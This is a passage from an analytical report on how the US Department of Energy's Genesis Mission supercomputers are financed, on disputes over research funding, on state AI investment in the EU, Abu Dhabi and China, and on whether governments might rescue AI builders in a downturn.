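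The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) says that government and industry will share the investment and the computing power. It does not state the price, how the cost will be divided or who will own the machines. Lockwood thinks Oracle may install Equinox as a "Dedicated Region", a piece of its cloud inside a customer's building. Oracle normally owns the equipment in these regions and charges customers to use it. He finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice.

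Progress has been slow. In October 2025 the department said construction of Equinox would begin immediately, and ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave a delivery date in the first half of 2026. In mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as in the planning stages, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* called them "still in early stages of development". Equinox had evidently not opened by late November, since Amir's article calls Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Solstice has never had a public delivery date.

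| Machine | Size | Who pays | Who may use it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | about 4,000 AMD chips | the department and AMD, in unpublished shares | half for Genesis researchers, half for AMD and other paying users | running |
| Discovery | 3 to 5 times Frontier's performance | the department, by ordinary procurement | researchers, and perhaps companies | due in 2028 |
| Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia chips | the department and companies, in unpublished shares | both sides | in planning at mid-year, first due in 2026 |
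| Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia chips | the department and companies, in unpublished shares | both sides | in planning at mid-year, no delivery date |

### Could the department have bought them?

The Next Platform tried to work out the terms from the likely prices. It guessed that Solstice would cost $6 billion and Discovery $4 billion. The $10 billion total is more than the Office of Science's entire fiscal 2025 budget of $8.24 billion. The Next Platform concluded that the government cannot afford machines of this size and must be renting part of their capacity, probably at a higher cost than owning them.

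The $4 billion guess for Discovery looks far too high. The department and AMD both put Lux and Discovery together at about $1 billion of public and private money. The Next Platform's guess for Solstice works out to $60,000 a chip, including servers and networking. At that price Lux would cost about $240 million, leaving roughly $760 million for Discovery, less than a fifth of the guess. The Next Platform had also seen a figure of only $500 million for Discovery.

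The comparison also sets the full price of two machines against one year's budget. Spread over five years, as in a lease, $760 million is about $150 million a year. Paying that would be difficult but possible for the Oak Ridge centre, as it is more than half of the centre's current $275 million budget.

The reasoning is stronger for Solstice. Colossus cost an estimated $35,000 a chip in 2025. At that price, Solstice would cost $3.5 billion, or $700 million a year for five years, before electricity. The Argonne centre's whole budget is $238 million. So even if the $6 billion guess is well off, the department almost certainly cannot buy Solstice from its normal computing budget. This does not mean the department has agreed to rent anything. Congress could grant the money, the companies could pay for most of the machine themselves, or they might never build it at the announced size.

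### The money behind the Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It is meant to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting the government's supercomputers, laboratories and data to AI. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the $5 billion the White House promised in July comes from around 15 federal agencies, and that companies have committed another $2.5 billion.

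The companies contribute mostly AI tools and computing credits, which researchers can use to run work on the companies' machines, rather than cash. In October 2026, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in such tools and credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The October total probably includes earlier promises, because the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) already listed more than $800 million in partner commitments in July, and adding that to the October total gives more than the $2.5 billion reported in November.

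Giving researchers credits costs a company little more than the electricity when its machines are idle, but when they are full it turns away a paying customer for every researcher it admits. Credits should therefore be cheapest to give in a slump, which is when public laboratories might need them most, but a company that is short of cash may also end its programme. Microsoft's contribution is limited to $40 million in credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and support, as Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

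The federal share still depends on Congress. Both chambers have rejected the $1.2 billion request for the AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, or 39% of the request. Congress has until 11 December to agree on a final figure. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

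### Did the mission take money from other research?

The administration has promoted Genesis while proposing cuts to the agencies that carry it out (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Critics suspect that its funding comes from other sciences' budgets. When the department reorganised in late 2025, an observer told the journalist Adrian Cho that "we can't abandon the rest of science".

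Almeida (2026) makes the most specific accusation, on the blog of a company that sells tools for grant applicants. He writes that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third because the department was moving money to Genesis, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding roughly steady. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has disputed reports that his office diverts research funds.

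*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, gives better evidence about where the money came from. The department had awarded $320 million to build the mission's computing platform and offered another $294 million to research teams. Most of this came from the department's regular appropriations or the laboratories' own research funds, and some came from a large 2025 budget law. The two sums total between 7 and 8% of one year's Office of Science budget.

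Some of these awards continue AI projects that the Office of Science already paid for, and putting those projects under the Genesis name takes nothing from nuclear physics. New awards do take money from it, because the budget is fixed. Nobody outside the department can tell how much of the $614 million went to new awards without figures for each programme before and after. The general complaint is well founded, since Genesis has so far drawn mainly on money that Congress granted for research anyway. The claim of a one-third cut comes from a vendor's blog and needs a stronger source.

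### State money in Europe, Abu Dhabi and China

According to The Next Platform, governments around the world are turning their national computing centres into AI data centres under national control. The European Union, Abu Dhabi and China have each put public money into AI clusters on different terms.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", clusters with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Under the rules it proposed that year, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries would pay at least the same amount. If a site needed €4 billion of equipment and the countries paid the minimum, the EU would pay €680 million, the countries together another €680 million, and companies the remaining €2.64 billion. Such a site is as exposed as a private one to investors changing their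 minds, because public money would cover only about a third of the equipment.

Abu Dhabi invests for a return through MGX, a firm that its state investment company Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024. In January 2025 MGX became one of the first shareholders in Stargate, a venture with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A few months later the United Arab Emirates agreed to a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home.

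A sovereign fund can keep investing after banks and bondholders have stopped, because its money comes from oil and past investments and it does not have to repay lenders on a fixed date. But it would also lose money in a slump, and its managers may not want to lose more. Sovereign funds are also limited in size. Mubadala managed about $330 billion at the end of 2024, roughly a third of what the nine largest cloud companies will spend on capex in 2026.

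China's national and local governments support both the builders and the users of AI clusters. In January 2025 the state set up a fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI companies. Shanghai offered 600 million yuan ($84 million) in vouchers that year to help companies rent computing power, and some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

This support kept construction going when demand was weak. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that as much as 80% of China's newly built AI computing capacity was idle. Many local governments had backed data centres to stimulate their economies, and developers had built them in places or with equipment that AI companies did not want. The 80% figure is an upper estimate and predates the 2026 surge in demand. Even so, public money can clearly make spending less sensitive to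 revenue, but it can also lead to machines that few people use.

### Public buyers in a slump

Public demand could in principle steady the companies' spending. A government buys computing for defence and science whether or not chatbots make money, and it can spend more in a recession. In 2009 Congress gave the Office of Science an extra $1.6 billion as part of its economic stimulus.

The amounts are too small to matter much for the industry. If the nine cloud companies cut their $957 billion of capex by a fifth, suppliers would lose $191 billion of orders in a year. The $5 billion of federal money for Genesis would replace less than 3% of those orders, even if the agencies spent all of it on hardware at once. The United States could fill the gap if it treated AI clusters as weapons, but that would take a sum equal to about a fifth of its defence budget, which is very roughly $1 trillion a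 year.

Even for a single company such as Oracle, which is building Solstice, a public contract can be small next to private ones. At The Next Platform's price of $6 billion, Solstice would be worth only 2% of Oracle's $300 billion in contracts with OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, the Department of Energy could not make up the loss.

### What the laboratories would lose if the boom ended

Companies' decisions affect public machines much more than the reverse, because a company that pulls out could easily cause a public machine to be cancelled. If OpenAI sold too few chatbot subscriptions to keep paying Oracle, for example, Oracle would have good reason to drop Solstice, which is planned for Argonne and has no published contract or delivery date.

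Lux is safer because AMD has already invested and the machine is running. Suppose a shared machine costs $60 million a year to own and operate, and companies pay half. If they leave, the laboratory has to find another $30 million a year or run fewer nodes. If they paid for their half of the hardware in advance, the laboratory only has to replace their share of the running costs. Their departure would then affect the next machine most, because a laboratory with $30 million a year could afford only a machine half the size.

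Research grants now also depend on companies. Large teams that applied for the mission's $293 million competition needed a private partner, and more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 awards, according to Wilkinson. By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Many could presumably continue without a partner's money, but they might lose the models and computing credits their plans rely on.

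Scientists may have reason to welcome the dependence. The Next Platform points out that if a government agrees to buy four times as much computing capacity because half of the machine's time will go to AI, the other half still gives simulation twice as much computing as before. So far, budgets have not come close to quadrupling, and chips built for AI are less suited to simulation. Lux can do 20 exaflops of the low-precision arithmetic used to train AI models but only 0.317 exaflops of high-precision arithmetic. It came 14th on the November 2026 TOP500 with 0.221 exaflops, about an eighth of El Capitan's score.

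Laboratories could gain from a slump. Chips would be cheaper, second-hand clusters would be for sale, and suppliers would again compete for public contracts, so a secure appropriation would buy far more computing. These gains would go to centres that had kept their own budgets, since those that had let partners pay for their computing would have less to spend.

Public science as a whole does not yet depend on the AI boom. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan were bought under ordinary contracts, and Discovery will be too. Public science depends on the boom most for large AI machines, which the Department of Energy wants but cannot pay for alone.

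### Rescuing a failed builder

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make loans for AI chips cheaper. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major AI developers, so others would replace one that failed.

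That argument works for the failure of one company through its own mistakes. It is much weaker if AI revenue disappoints across the industry.

Governments help companies they consider strategic. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Governments that describe AI as a race with a rival would be reluctant to let their leading developers close, and AI companies now also supply tools to the national laboratories. But rescuing the AI industry would cost far more than rescuing Intel. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at over $4 trillion, and Congress has just refused $1.2 billion for an AI office.

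The government could also protect what it needs more cheaply, by lending a bankrupt owner enough to keep the machines running or by controlling who buys them. When WorldCom failed in 2002, the US government did not bail out its shareholders or bondholders, but its network kept carrying calls and internet traffic throughout the bankruptcy.

Even a full rescue might not restore the spending. The US government saved General Motors in 2009, but the company still closed factories and dropped several brands because it could make more cars than people wanted. Similarly, a rescued AI company with unused data centres would have little reason to order more chips.

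Tax law already gives the builders some help. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profit in the year they buy it. At the 21% federal rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion in tax at once, instead of $420 million a year if it spread the deduction evenly over five years. The total is the same, but the company gets the cash sooner and can spend it on more chips. Because this support rises and falls with capital spending, it strengthens a boom but does little in a slump.

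The prospect of a rescue could have a similar effect, because lenders who expect the government to cover their losses will accept lower interest and lend for longer. The companies could then keep building after private lenders would otherwise have stopped lending, and they would owe more when the money ran out. If the government then kept its word and refused to pay, spending would fall further than if nobody had expected a rescue.
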